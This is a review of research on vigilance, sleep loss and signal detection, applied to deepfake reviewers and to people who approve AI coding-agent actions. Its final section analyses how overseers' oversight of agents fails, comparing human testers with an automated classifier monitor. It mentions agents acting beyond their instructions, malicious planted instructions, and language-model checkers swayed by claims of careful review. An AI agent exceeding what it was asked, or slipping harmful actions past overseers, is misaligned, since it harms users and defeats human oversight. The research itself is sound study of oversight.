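A viewer who lapses on a fifth of the subtle clips gets exactly the same hit and false alarm rates as one who never lapses but has a true d′ of 0.98 and a criterion of 0.29. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley point out in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that two rates are too few to estimate sensitivity, criterion and lapses separately.

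Obvious fakes can help tell the two viewers apart. Suppose both also see some fakes so crude that a fresh viewer would have a d′ of 4. The viewer who lapses misses a fifth of them because she takes nothing in on those trials. If the other viewer's sensitivity has dropped by the same proportion for crude and subtle fakes, she still catches about 99% of the crude ones.

#### Psychometric curves

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used this idea in a visual task with 99 young adults. A psychometric curve plots how often people report a signal against how strong the signal is, usually in an S shape. A stricter criterion moves the whole curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they report it. A loss of sensitivity makes the slope gentler. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because people sometimes miss even the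 strongest signals. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three changes when they compared the first and last parts of the watch.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the stricter criterion and the lapses, but not the loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from 553 people who had done a different task. When the researchers fitted psychometric curves to the data, lapses accounted for the fall in sensitivity that an earlier analysis had found. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses.

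The clearest evidence against a loss of sensitivity comes from *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint on 356 people who judged the distance between two small marks. The researchers showed the marks in flickering visual noise, 40 times a minute, to encourage any loss of sensitivity that could occur. People became stricter and lapsed more often, but the data strongly favoured a model in which their sensitivity did not change. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a poorly specified statistical model.

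Gyles and colleagues tested a task closer to an overseer's job. Participants imagined they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four numbers representing network activity, and they pressed a key if the numbers looked malicious overall. The numbers were malicious on 20% of trials. The watch lasted 12 minutes, and the analysis included 180 people.

| Study | People | Sensitivity | Criterion | Lapses |
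|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarley and Yamani | 99 | fell | stricter | more frequent |
| Román-Caballero and colleagues | 553 | no clear change | stricter | more frequent |
| *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* | 356 | no change | stricter | more frequent |
| Gyles and colleagues | 180 | improved | no change | more frequent |

In the cybersecurity task, lapses rose from about 5% to 7% of trials, but people also became better at judging the numbers. The two changes partly cancelled out, and the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Participants seemed to answer "malicious" in about 70% of lapses early on and 56% later, although doing nothing would have meant "normal", the answer the simple lapse model assumes. Lapses were rare, so these estimates are rough, but they show that inattentive people don't always let an item pass.

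A rise of two percentage points in lapses would barely affect d′, so the 12-minute experiments don't show that lapses caused the 20% losses in older and longer watches. McCarley and Yamani took part in several of the newer studies, so those studies aren't fully independent of one another. The reanalysis by Román-Caballero and colleagues is useful partly because it used another team's task.

### Professionals at work

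Detection often declines less at work than in the laboratory. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England (*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*). Screening found cancer in 0.82% of the women. The experts worked at their own pace and chose when to rest.

Cancer detection showed no statistically significant fall over 200 consecutive cases, which would take a typical reader about two hours. The share of women recalled for further tests dropped from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because fewer healthy women were recalled. Readers also sped up, from 74 seconds per case to 55. Easier cases coming later did not cause these changes. In part of the study, two experts read the same cases in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on.

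A modest fall in detection is still possible. The odds of finding a cancer fell by an estimated 0.2% for every five extra cases (95% interval from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise). Over 200 cases, that adds up to a fall of about 8% (interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 3%).

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts probably became stricter without losing sensitivity. If readers start a session by recalling women with only faint signs of cancer, they can become somewhat stricter and spare many healthy women a recall while missing few cancers. Someone who is already reluctant to report a signal would miss more real ones after a similar shift. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, radiologists' cancer detection rate fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false recalls fell by 19%.

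Evidence from other jobs is mixed. Wartime radar operators detected fewer submarines after 30 minutes and fewer aircraft after 45, but the report of these declines gave few details about the measurements. A later study mixed simulated aircraft into live air traffic and found no decline in detection among 16 operators. In an airport study, baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour, taking breaks when they wanted, caught as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes.

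### Why detection falls

Changing expectations could explain why people become stricter. Training often includes many signals, so people begin a watch expecting more than they will see. As they learn how rare signals are, they report fewer. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, notes that newly trained operators decline more than experienced ones, and that training them with rare signals reduces the decline. She also describes a possible vicious circle in which each missed signal makes signals seem rarer, so the person becomes stricter and misses more. A moderator who never learns about the fakes she let through could fall into this circle.

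Learning can't be the whole explanation, though. The mammogram readers already knew that cancer was rare, yet they became stricter during each session and partly returned to their earlier criterion after a break of 20 minutes or more.

Psychologists have three main explanations for the loss of attention itself. The first is that sustained watching uses up a limited mental capacity. The second, resource control theory, is that capacity stays the same but more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. The third is that people stop trying because the work is dull and brings little reward. The table shows what each explanation suggests about breaks, pay and difficulty, although researchers have not always stated their theories precisely enough to rule out other predictions.

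| Explanation | Breaks | Pay | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted capacity | Help if they are long enough for capacity to recover | Helps little once capacity is low | Steeper decline |
| Mind-wandering | Even a short interruption helps by bringing attention back | Helps if people can control the drift | Gentler decline if the task is absorbing |
| Falling motivation | Help if people return more willing to work | Helps most | Depends on whether difficulty interests or discourages people |

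The half-hour break in Mackworth's experiment fits all three explanations, but short interruptions help more in telling them apart. Klein and Feltmate describe a clock experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Running out of capacity does not easily explain this result or the recovery after Mackworth's telephone message, unless capacity can recover within seconds.

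The message could have worked by renewing motivation or by breaking the monotony. Gawron cites an experiment in which people did better under threat of electric shock, so incentives apparently matter. But they may have done better overall without declining more slowly, and a threat may affect people differently from pay. Pay also seems more likely to prevent deliberate mind-wandering than the unintentional kind, a distinction drawn in *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance* (Martínez-Pérez, Baxos and colleagues, 2021).

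The evidence on difficulty is inconsistent. Detection declines more steeply at a fast pace and under heavy memory demands, which supports depletion. Grier et al. (2003) also report that people rate long watches as mentally demanding, contrary to the older view that watches are too easy to keep anyone alert. But concentrating on something dull also takes effort, so high ratings don't rule out mind-wandering. Some complex tasks, including those of Adams and colleagues, produced almost no decline. In one experiment with pairs of digits, detection even improved over time when the rule for spotting a signal was complicated, although a later team could not reproduce this.

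Depletion fits the recent curve studies worst, because it predicts a loss of sensitivity that most of them did not find. Mind-wandering fits the rise in lapses better, and also predicted many of the misses in the search experiment by Dewis and colleagues. Klein and Feltmate expect no single theory to explain every watch, which seems reasonable given how much the results vary between tasks.

### From dials and scans to AI fakes

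Experiments on AI fakes are usually too short to show how a long watch affects detection. In *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images* (de Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2025), 255 engineering students saw 40 pairs of pictures and picked the AI-generated one in each. They had at most five seconds per pair, followed by about two seconds of feedback, so the test took around five minutes. The paper does not report whether accuracy changed between the first pair and the last.

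Accuracy rose slightly during the voice-clone experiment by Gohsen and colleagues, which suggests that practice may have outweighed any fatigue, but a few dozen clips are a poor guide to an eight-hour shift. In their review of deepfake detection, Somoray and colleagues list cognitive ability, analytical thinking, the quality of the fake and familiarity with the person shown as influences on performance, but their summary does not mention time on task.

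The workplace studies described above covered radiologists, baggage screeners and radar operators, not content moderators or fact-checkers. Any claim about how moderators' or fact-checkers' performance changes during a shift is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on how their work is organised.

Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment in which signals made up between 2% and 36% of items. Over time, people became less willing to report a signal, especially when signals were rare, but their ability to tell signals from other items did not change. A bank clerk who sees one fake identity video among hundreds of genuine ones is in a similar position, particularly if nobody tells her about the fakes she missed.

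The effect is usually weaker at a moderator's pace. A moderator who spends 30 seconds on each video judges two a minute, whereas Parasuraman's fast tasks presented at least 24 items a minute. At two a minute, the meta-analysis by See and colleagues gives little reason to expect a large loss of sensitivity when she compares a clip with her memory of the real person. A moderator who flicks through thumbnails, one every second or two, is much closer to the laboratory conditions.

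It also matters whether the evidence stays available. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline for signals that remain until someone responds. A fact-checker can replay a suspicious clip, so she can still catch a flaw she missed while distracted. On a live video call, a flaw at the edge of a face may last half a second, and anyone whose mind wanders at that moment will miss it. An overseer can usually reread a proposed command, but after a long run of harmless requests she may not read it at all.

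Practice could protect some reviewers. The National Academies chapter describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which several hundred practice trials made detection automatic, and performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. A moderator who has seen thousands of fakes from one generator might come to spot its typical flaws with little effort. She would probably lose that advantage with a new generator that had different flaws.

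A long experiment with deepfakes could avoid a problem in older vigilance research, where false alarms were often too rare to show a clear drop. People often call real clips fake, so a drop would be visible, and researchers could easily distinguish a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity. They would still need to include some obvious fakes to detect lapses in attention.

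## What lost sleep and night work do to detection

Lost sleep makes attention unreliable, so people alternate between judging normally and taking in little or nothing. It can impair a moderator from her first clip, whereas the fatigue of long monitoring builds up as she works. The people who receive deceptive content are often tired too. About 30% of American adults say they sleep less than recommended (Jones, Kaizi-Lutu and Basner, 2024, *Why We Need Sleep*).

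No published experiment appears to have tested sleep-deprived people on AI-generated faces, voices or text. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of deaf and hearing viewers, notes that research on deepfake detection has largely assumed a "default viewer". The nearest evidence comes from people who compared photographs of faces, read X-rays or searched luggage, so any conclusion about AI fakes is an inference from those tasks.

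### Unstable attention

The standard test of a tired person's attention is the psychomotor vigilance task. The person watches a screen for 10 or 20 minutes and presses a button whenever a running counter appears, at random intervals of a few seconds. Researchers count very slow responses as lapses.

In 2001, Doran, Van Dongen and Dinges published results from people who took this test every two hours while staying awake for 88 hours. Average reaction times rose, but the bigger change was in consistency. Many responses were still nearly normal, while others took several seconds. Doran and colleagues called this state instability, which they explained as the drive to sleep repeatedly interrupting wakefulness and the person's effort to stay awake repeatedly restoring attention.

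Average reaction time can hide most of the effect of night work. In *Effects of Shift Work on the Postural and Psychomotor Performance*, Narciso, Barela and colleagues (2016) tested 20 sleep-laboratory technicians before and after a 12-hour night shift. Their mean reaction time rose by only 13%, but lapses rose by 425%.

The body clock also lowers alertness at night, whatever time a person got up. *Daily arousal variation has little effect on sustained attention performance* describes a study by Riley and colleagues in which people did best between 9 and 11 a.m., and their performance declined fastest between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. Their sensitivity varied with the time of day, but their criterion did not. *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test* analysed about 95,000 alertness tests of air ambulance crews. Crews failed 2.8% of tests between midnight and 6 a.m. and 2.1% at other times. Crew members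 who had slept less than four hours failed 4.5%.

Basner and colleagues measured the effects of sleep loss and time on task in the same people (*Effects of night work, sleep loss and time on task*, 2008). Their 24 volunteers searched simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives over five days, including 35 hours without sleep. Time on task changed how readily the volunteers reported a weapon (their criterion) but not how well they distinguished bags with weapons from bags without (their sensitivity). Sensitivity fell during the night and was still lower the next day.

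#### Which tasks suffer most

Lim and Dinges combined 70 papers on short-term sleep deprivation in a 2010 meta-analysis. The largest effect was on simple attention tests, where lapses increased by about 0.78 standard deviations. Accuracy fell by roughly half a standard deviation on working-memory tasks and more complex attention tasks. On reasoning problems it fell by 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

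Sleep loss impairs only some kinds of attention. In *Acute Sleep Restriction Has Differential Effects on Components of Attention*, people who spent only three hours in bed for one night were worse at staying vigilant and filtering out distractions, but could still direct their attention to a place and switch between tasks. *The impact of sleep loss on sustained and transient attention* found that restricted sleep impaired sustained attention but not the brief attention needed to spot an item in a rapid sequence.

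Fatigue can impair hard judgements too. Simple tests are usually monotonous, while an interesting problem may rouse a tired person for a few minutes. But when researchers vary difficulty within one task, performance often falls more on the harder version. Santhi, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment*, put 18 people through four simulated day shifts and then three night shifts. Sensitivity fell at night on both an easy and a hard visual search, but the first night was clearly the worst only on the hard one. Spotting a subtle deepfake is more like the hard search, although reviewing a long queue of clips would also be monotonous.

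### Slower and less steady evidence

The diffusion decision model can show which part of a judgement sleep loss affects. In this model, evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary for one answer or the other. The average speed of this build-up is the drift rate, which *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* describes as the ratio of signal to noise in the evidence. This makes it the parameter closest to sensitivity. The distance between the boundaries represents caution, and a shorter distance lowers measured d′ without favouring either answer. The starting point represents any bias toward "real" or "fake", as *Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time* explains, and this bias shifts the criterion.

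Ratcliff and Van Dongen adapted the model to the vigilance task in 2011. Their version has only one boundary because the person has only one response to make. A lower drift rate explained the general slowing after sleep loss. In the model, the drift rate also varies from trial to trial, and when it is close to zero, the evidence takes seconds to reach the boundary. Such a trial looks like a lapse, even though the person never completely stopped paying attention.

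The variation matters for anyone who hopes to make up for tiredness by looking longer. With a steady rate, d′ after t seconds is 2v√t ÷ s, where v is the evidence gained per second and s is the noise after one second. If v varies between trials with a standard deviation of η, the unsteady rate adds η²t² to the variance of s²t that comes from the noise, so:

d′ = 2v√t ÷ √(s² + η²t)

With s equal to 1, a rested viewer with a steady rate of 0.5 reaches a d′ of 2.0 in four seconds. If tiredness lowers her rate to 0.4, she needs 6.25 seconds to reach 2.0. If her rate also varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, she needs about 14 seconds, and her d′ can't exceed 2v ÷ η, or about 2.7, however long she looks.

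Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues (2026), in *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, fitted a two-boundary version of the model to responses from 40 people after a night without sleep. Participants held down a mouse button and released it only when a picture fitted a rule. The easy rule concerned colour alone, and the hard rule combined the opposite colour with whether the picture showed something living. Drift rate fell only under the hard rule. Participants made more premature and wrong responses but didn't miss responses more often, so the errors don't look like simple lapses. The result is tentative because each person completed only 16 trials under each rule, which is very few for estimating a drift rate.

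Studies have found mixed effects of sleep loss on caution. Schlitter and colleagues cite some in which the boundaries moved apart and others in which they moved closer together. In their own data, the boundaries did not move significantly after the sleepless night but were closer together after a short recovery night.

Sleep loss can also shift the criterion alone. In *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot*, people had to shoot armed targets in a simulation and spare unarmed ones. Participants short of sleep were readier to shoot (their criterion was −0.155, compared with −0.025 for rested participants), but d′ did not differ significantly. It is hard to tell from this which way sleep loss would shift the criterion for deepfakes. If sleepy people favour the quick or habitual action, a moderator might flag more clips, while an overseer might approve more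 requests.

### Comparing faces

Bank staff who check identity videos have to decide whether the face on the screen belongs to the person on the document. In *Perceptual impairment in face identification with poor sleep*, Beattie, Walsh and colleagues (2016) tested this skill with 40 pairs of photographs of unfamiliar people. Half the pairs showed the same person and half showed two people who looked alike. Participants had no time limit.

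In the first experiment, 25 visitors to a science centre had symptoms of insomnia and 77 did not. The insomnia group detected a smaller share of the mismatched pairs, which represent impostors (an effect of 0.48 standard deviations), and had about the same false alarm rate. The groups did not differ significantly in daytime sleepiness, so something else about insomnia, such as anxiety or low mood, may explain the errors.

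The second experiment is closer to ordinary sleep loss. It compared 25 people who had slept no more than 6.5 hours on each of the previous three nights with 25 who had slept at least seven. The short sleepers averaged about five hours and made more errors overall, by 0.74 standard deviations. This time they made significantly more false alarms, judging two photographs of one person to show different people. They also missed somewhat more impostors, but that difference could be due to chance.

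Both experiments suggest a loss of sensitivity but give no consistent sign of a shift in criterion. Neither assigned people to lose sleep, so poor sleep may not have caused the errors. Matching faces is only part of detecting a deepfake. A good face swap looks like the person on the document, so a clerk may match the faces correctly and still accept the fake.

### Reading X-rays after a night shift

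Radiologists, like reviewers of deepfakes, look for subtle flaws in a picture that stays on the screen. *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns* (Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues, 2018) tested 12 radiologists on 20 bone X-rays, 15 of which showed a fracture. Each took the test once near the end of a normal nine-hour day and once after a nine-hour night shift. They had worked for a similar time before both sessions, so the number of hours worked probably does not explain the difference in their results.

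The table compares their results with those from *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Object-Selective Attention*, in which 23 people watched for pictures of faces or houses. The d′ and c values come from applying the standard formulas to the pooled or average rates.

| Task | Condition | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding fractures | After a normal day | 0.69 | 0.07 | 1.99 | 0.50 |
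| Finding fractures | After a night shift | 0.60 | 0.12 | 1.45 | 0.47 |
| Spotting faces or houses | Rested | 0.91 | 0.04 | 3.08 | 0.20 |
| Spotting faces or houses | Sleep-deprived | 0.75 | 0.05 | 2.34 | 0.48 |

The radiologists' sensitivity was about a quarter lower after a night shift than after a normal day, and their criterion barely changed. They made only four false alarms after a normal day and seven after a night shift, so the exact values are uncertain, but the AUC also fell, from 0.93 to 0.81.

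Lapses could account for most of the change in the task with faces and houses. If people had missed everything on 17% of trials, the hit rate would have dropped from 91% to 75%, and false alarms would have fallen by less than one percentage point, too little to notice. Lapses explain the radiologists' results less well, because the radiologists kept working but did so inefficiently. After a night shift, they spent 36 seconds on each case, up from 25 after a normal day, and took longer to first look at the fracture. They also spent less time looking at the fractures they missed after a night shift than at those they missed after a normal day.

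If a night shift reduced sensitivity to deepfakes by the same proportion as in the fracture study, a viewer's d′ of 1.20 would fall to about 0.87. With a neutral criterion, she would miss about 33% of fakes instead of 27%. This calculation assumes that the result of one small study of fractures also applies to video, which nobody has tested.

#### Hospital records

Records from real shifts show smaller and less consistent effects. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports a study in which the rate of major discrepancies between radiologists rose from 0.13% during the day to 0.14% overnight for ordinary X-rays, ultrasound and CT. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, it rose from 0.15% to 0.23%.

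Other records show no reliable rise in errors. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* found no significant difference in accuracy between hours of the night in 993 overnight scans. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant difference in errors between morning, evening and night in 1,006 X-rays, though a published *Correction* adds that trainees made more errors at night. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found slightly fewer corrections at night, but the difference was not significant. The night staff in that hospital handled 20 reports an hour instead of 26 and had 24 hours of rest before each night shift.

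These null results suggest that a lighter workload and proper rest can offset some of the harm that Hanna and colleagues measured. They don't show that tired radiologists see as well as rested ones, because hospitals count only the errors that a second reader notices, and the patients and the workload differ at night.

### Searching luggage at night

The largest study of night work found no loss of detection. In *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues (2024) analysed about four million decisions by 1,437 screeners at a European airport. About once in every 50 bags, software showed an image of a bag with a known threat, so the researchers could measure misses. Screeners caught about 95% of these threats, with no significant difference between night, early-morning and standard morning shifts.

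False alarms averaged about 14% of bags. The rate rose by 0.31 percentage points on night shifts and 0.45 on early-morning shifts. With a hit rate of 95%, the night-time rise would lower d′ by only about 0.01. In relative terms, false alarms rose by 2% at night at the airport, compared with 16% in Basner's laboratory experiment.

The airport study mostly tested people who had started work early rather than stayed up. Its night shifts began between midnight and 3 a.m., and the researchers assumed that screeners had got up two or three hours earlier. Screeners also had some control over their hours, often worked similar shifts on consecutive days, and switched tasks after about 20 minutes. A moderator who starts a night shift after a full day awake has none of these advantages.

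In Santhi's simulation, participants had been awake for 17 hours when the first night shift began, and they had about three times as many lapses that night as on the day shifts. They also spent less time on each item as the displays became more crowded, even though they got feedback after every answer. By the third night they had improved, but they still did worse than on the day shifts.

There is no comparable evidence for phishing. The experiments described earlier varied time limits, workload and stress, not sleep or the time of day.

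### Whether tired people know

People can usually tell that they are sleepy. Santhi's participants rated their alertness at 71 out of 100 by day and 39 on the first night. But tired people often underestimate how much worse their decisions have become, as Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2017) note in *Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation*.

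The problem may be worse when people lose a little sleep every night. In a 2003 experiment by Van Dongen and colleagues, people who spent six hours or less in bed each night kept getting worse on the vigilance task over two weeks. Their ratings of sleepiness rose at first and then changed little, so they seem to have got used to feeling tired even though their performance was still declining.

People's confidence in individual answers doesn't reliably fall when their accuracy does. In Beattie's first experiment, the insomnia group was more confident in its wrong answers than the controls were in theirs. In the second, the short sleepers were about as confident as the rested group. Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study with a simple line-judging task found no effect of sleep deprivation on how well confidence matched accuracy.

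In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) had 36 military personnel search sonar images of the sea floor over more than 24 hours awake, using software that highlighted possible threats but sometimes made mistakes. As they tired, their accuracy with the software stayed stable, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. The software may have protected their accuracy, but the experiment can't confirm this because participants worked without it only while they were still alert.

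If the same happens with deepfakes, sending a reviewer's low-confidence cases to a colleague would catch fewer errors at night, because the tired reviewer would be wrong more often without marking those cases as doubtful.

### What a nap or caffeine restores

Doran and colleagues gave a comparison group a two-hour nap every 12 hours, and that group's reaction times stayed much steadier over the 88 hours. But short sleep restores some abilities sooner than others. In the experiment by Schlitter and colleagues, three hours in bed after the sleepless night brought errors on the simplest reaction test back to normal, while errors on both tasks with a rule stayed high and the drift rate on the harder one stayed low. All of these measures recovered after another night with eight hours in bed.

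A moderator who naps after a sleepless night may therefore feel alert and respond quickly but still be poor at subtle judgements. A short reaction-time test at the start of her shift could also miss the problem.

Caffeine speeds up tired people's reactions and reduces their lapses for a few hours. It could help a reviewer who misses obvious fakes because her attention lapses, but she might still be unable to tell a subtle fake from a real clip. Schlitter and colleagues allowed no coffee in the laboratory, so their results don't show whether caffeine restores the drift rate.

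## People who approve or check the work of AI systems

Even a well-rested overseer can develop approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without examining them after seeing many harmless ones. A software developer who uses a coding agent (an AI system that writes code and runs commands on her computer) may get dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day, nearly all harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of requests. In a later count, the figure was 97%.

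Researchers have directly tested how people approve AI actions, so conclusions about approval depend less on inference from other tasks than conclusions about long periods of monitoring and lost sleep do.

### What an overseer has to detect

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating oversight as signal detection. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors, and these errors are the signal. For an agent, the signal can also be an action that is dangerous or that the user never asked for. Rejecting any of these is a hit, and rejecting sound work is a false alarm.

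People can disagree about what counts as an error. Whether a decision is unfair, unlike whether a video is forged, depends on the standard used to judge it. Langer and colleagues point out that researchers have to choose a standard of fairness before they can measure how well anyone detects unfairness. People can also disagree about whether an agent has made an error when it does something useful that nobody requested.

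An overseer's sensitivity depends on what she can see and what she knows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of agent security, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information. A preview of file changes gives much more. If the overseer can't tell what a command will do, reading it carefully won't help. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that spotting an error is useless unless the overseer has the power to stop it.

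As with rare fakes, her criterion depends on how often she expects errors and how bad she thinks each kind of mistake would be for her. If she rejects a harmless command, the agent stops immediately and she has to explain what she wanted, but the harm from approving a bad command may not be visible for weeks. The system's advice can also shift her criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that a system's recommendation changes how much evidence the user considers sufficient.

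Leaning toward approval is sometimes sensible. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) modelled people who try to tell good AI advice from bad. When the person and the AI were equally accurate, the person did best with no leaning either way, but when the AI was more accurate, accepting more of its advice helped. The model measures overall accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. An overseer who could miss an action that deletes a database should lean less toward approval than would maximize accuracy.

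### Why reliable systems get less checking

Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less as it proves reliable. For example, an AI system might make 50 errors in every 1,000 items, and a careful overseer who catches 80% of them would let 10 through. If an improved version makes only 10 errors in 1,000, but the overseer comes to trust it and stops checking, all 10 get through and the final output is no safer than before.

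Complacency resembles the low-prevalence effect because errors are rare in both cases. But people in the search experiments looked at every picture, whereas a complacent overseer may not look at all, so her misses are closer to lapses. In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) conclude from earlier research on automation that checking for errors afterwards fails when a system is highly reliable, partly because of complacency and partly because of the vigilance decrement.

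A good record may also increase people's trust in an AI system more than their trust in a person. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI advisers became more persuasive after being helpful, but human advisers did not. Whether the adviser was right made the clearest difference for human advisers. However, the AI advisers' messages were about four times as long, which may explain some of their influence.

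Complacency and approval fatigue are hard to separate in practice, because each harmless request interrupts the overseer, which could tire them, and also gives them more evidence that the agent behaves well. An experiment could separate the two by varying the number of requests while telling all participants the same thing about the agent's reliability.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

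The largest test of approval fatigue comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

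Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its blocking rate did not change with session length. The published totals are enough to calculate how often the tester and the classifier agreed.

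| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands the classifier missed may have looked less dangerous to everyone. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so these testers would have added almost nothing as a second check.

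#### Three explanations for the same decline

Explaining why testers blocked fewer commands later on requires both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, but Anthropic did not publish the false alarm rate. Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. Nearly all the commands in those prompts are presumably harmless, so 3% is a reasonable guess for the false alarm rate at the start of a session. The table shows three ways the hit rate could then have dropped from 17% to 5%.

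| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Measured d′ | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Later, if testers became less able to recognise danger | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Later, if testers became more reluctant to reject | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Later, if testers approved 71% of prompts unread | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |

In the second row, testers reject as many harmless commands as before, but the criterion still rises a little. This is because it is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which moves when the curves get closer.

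The false alarm rate, meaning how often testers reject harmless commands, would easily distinguish a loss of sensitivity from reluctance or unread prompts. Telling reluctance from unread prompts would be harder, because it depends on whether testers reject five or nine harmless commands in every 1,000. Recording how long testers looked at each prompt would help.

The commands were clearly dangerous, so the testers who approved them most likely had not read them. Missing a very crude fake during a long watch similarly suggests that the person did not take it in. If every tester who read the command blocked it, about 17% were reading early on and 5% after 50 prompts. But some testers may have read it and approved it anyway because they thought a test environment contained nothing worth protecting. Their approvals would then reflect their criterion for blocking a command, not a failure to notice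 the danger.

#### Rejected prompts and rejected plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but the rates would differ even if users read both with equal care, because many more plans than commands deserve rejection. A developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach.

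A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect overseer approves 99.9% of commands. The tester experiment is much stronger evidence because it shows what people did when they should have said no.

#### How far the result applies

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% is between different groups of people. People who click through quickly see more prompts. Unless the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous command, hasty testers may have been more common among those who saw it late, which would exaggerate the effect of repeated approvals.

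Because each person had only one trial, the results also can't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt or every tester reads about one prompt in seven. An employer could look for the careful readers in the first case, but choosing different people would achieve little in the second.

The testers were not working in their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. A developer with months of unsaved work would probably be more careful. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The commands were dangerous but not deceptive, and people would probably catch even fewer commands that looked routine, although the experiment did not test this.

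Anthropic also makes the product that the study favours, and published the results in its announcement that auto mode would become the default on most individual and team plans. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that people stop paying attention to repeated prompts, but noted that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. He asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions planted in outside material.

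Comparing the classifier with the testers also requires its false alarm rate, because a program that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' work. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Those rates give a d′ of about 3.6, far above any plausible value for the testers. The figure is rough because it relies on only 52 such actions and the classifier has since changed.

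An automated overseer that catches every error can still be useless if it raises too many false alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The models caught at least 99% of the errors overall. But when the recommendations came with a longer account of how carefully someone had checked them, some models rejected more of the correct ones. The most affected model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for the two most advanced models barely changed.

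Evidence from real work is consistent with the tester study but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work. A model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

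Anthropic's figures reflect how people ordinarily approve actions, not how well a person can review them. In its earlier article, the company wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### A short session with plain descriptions

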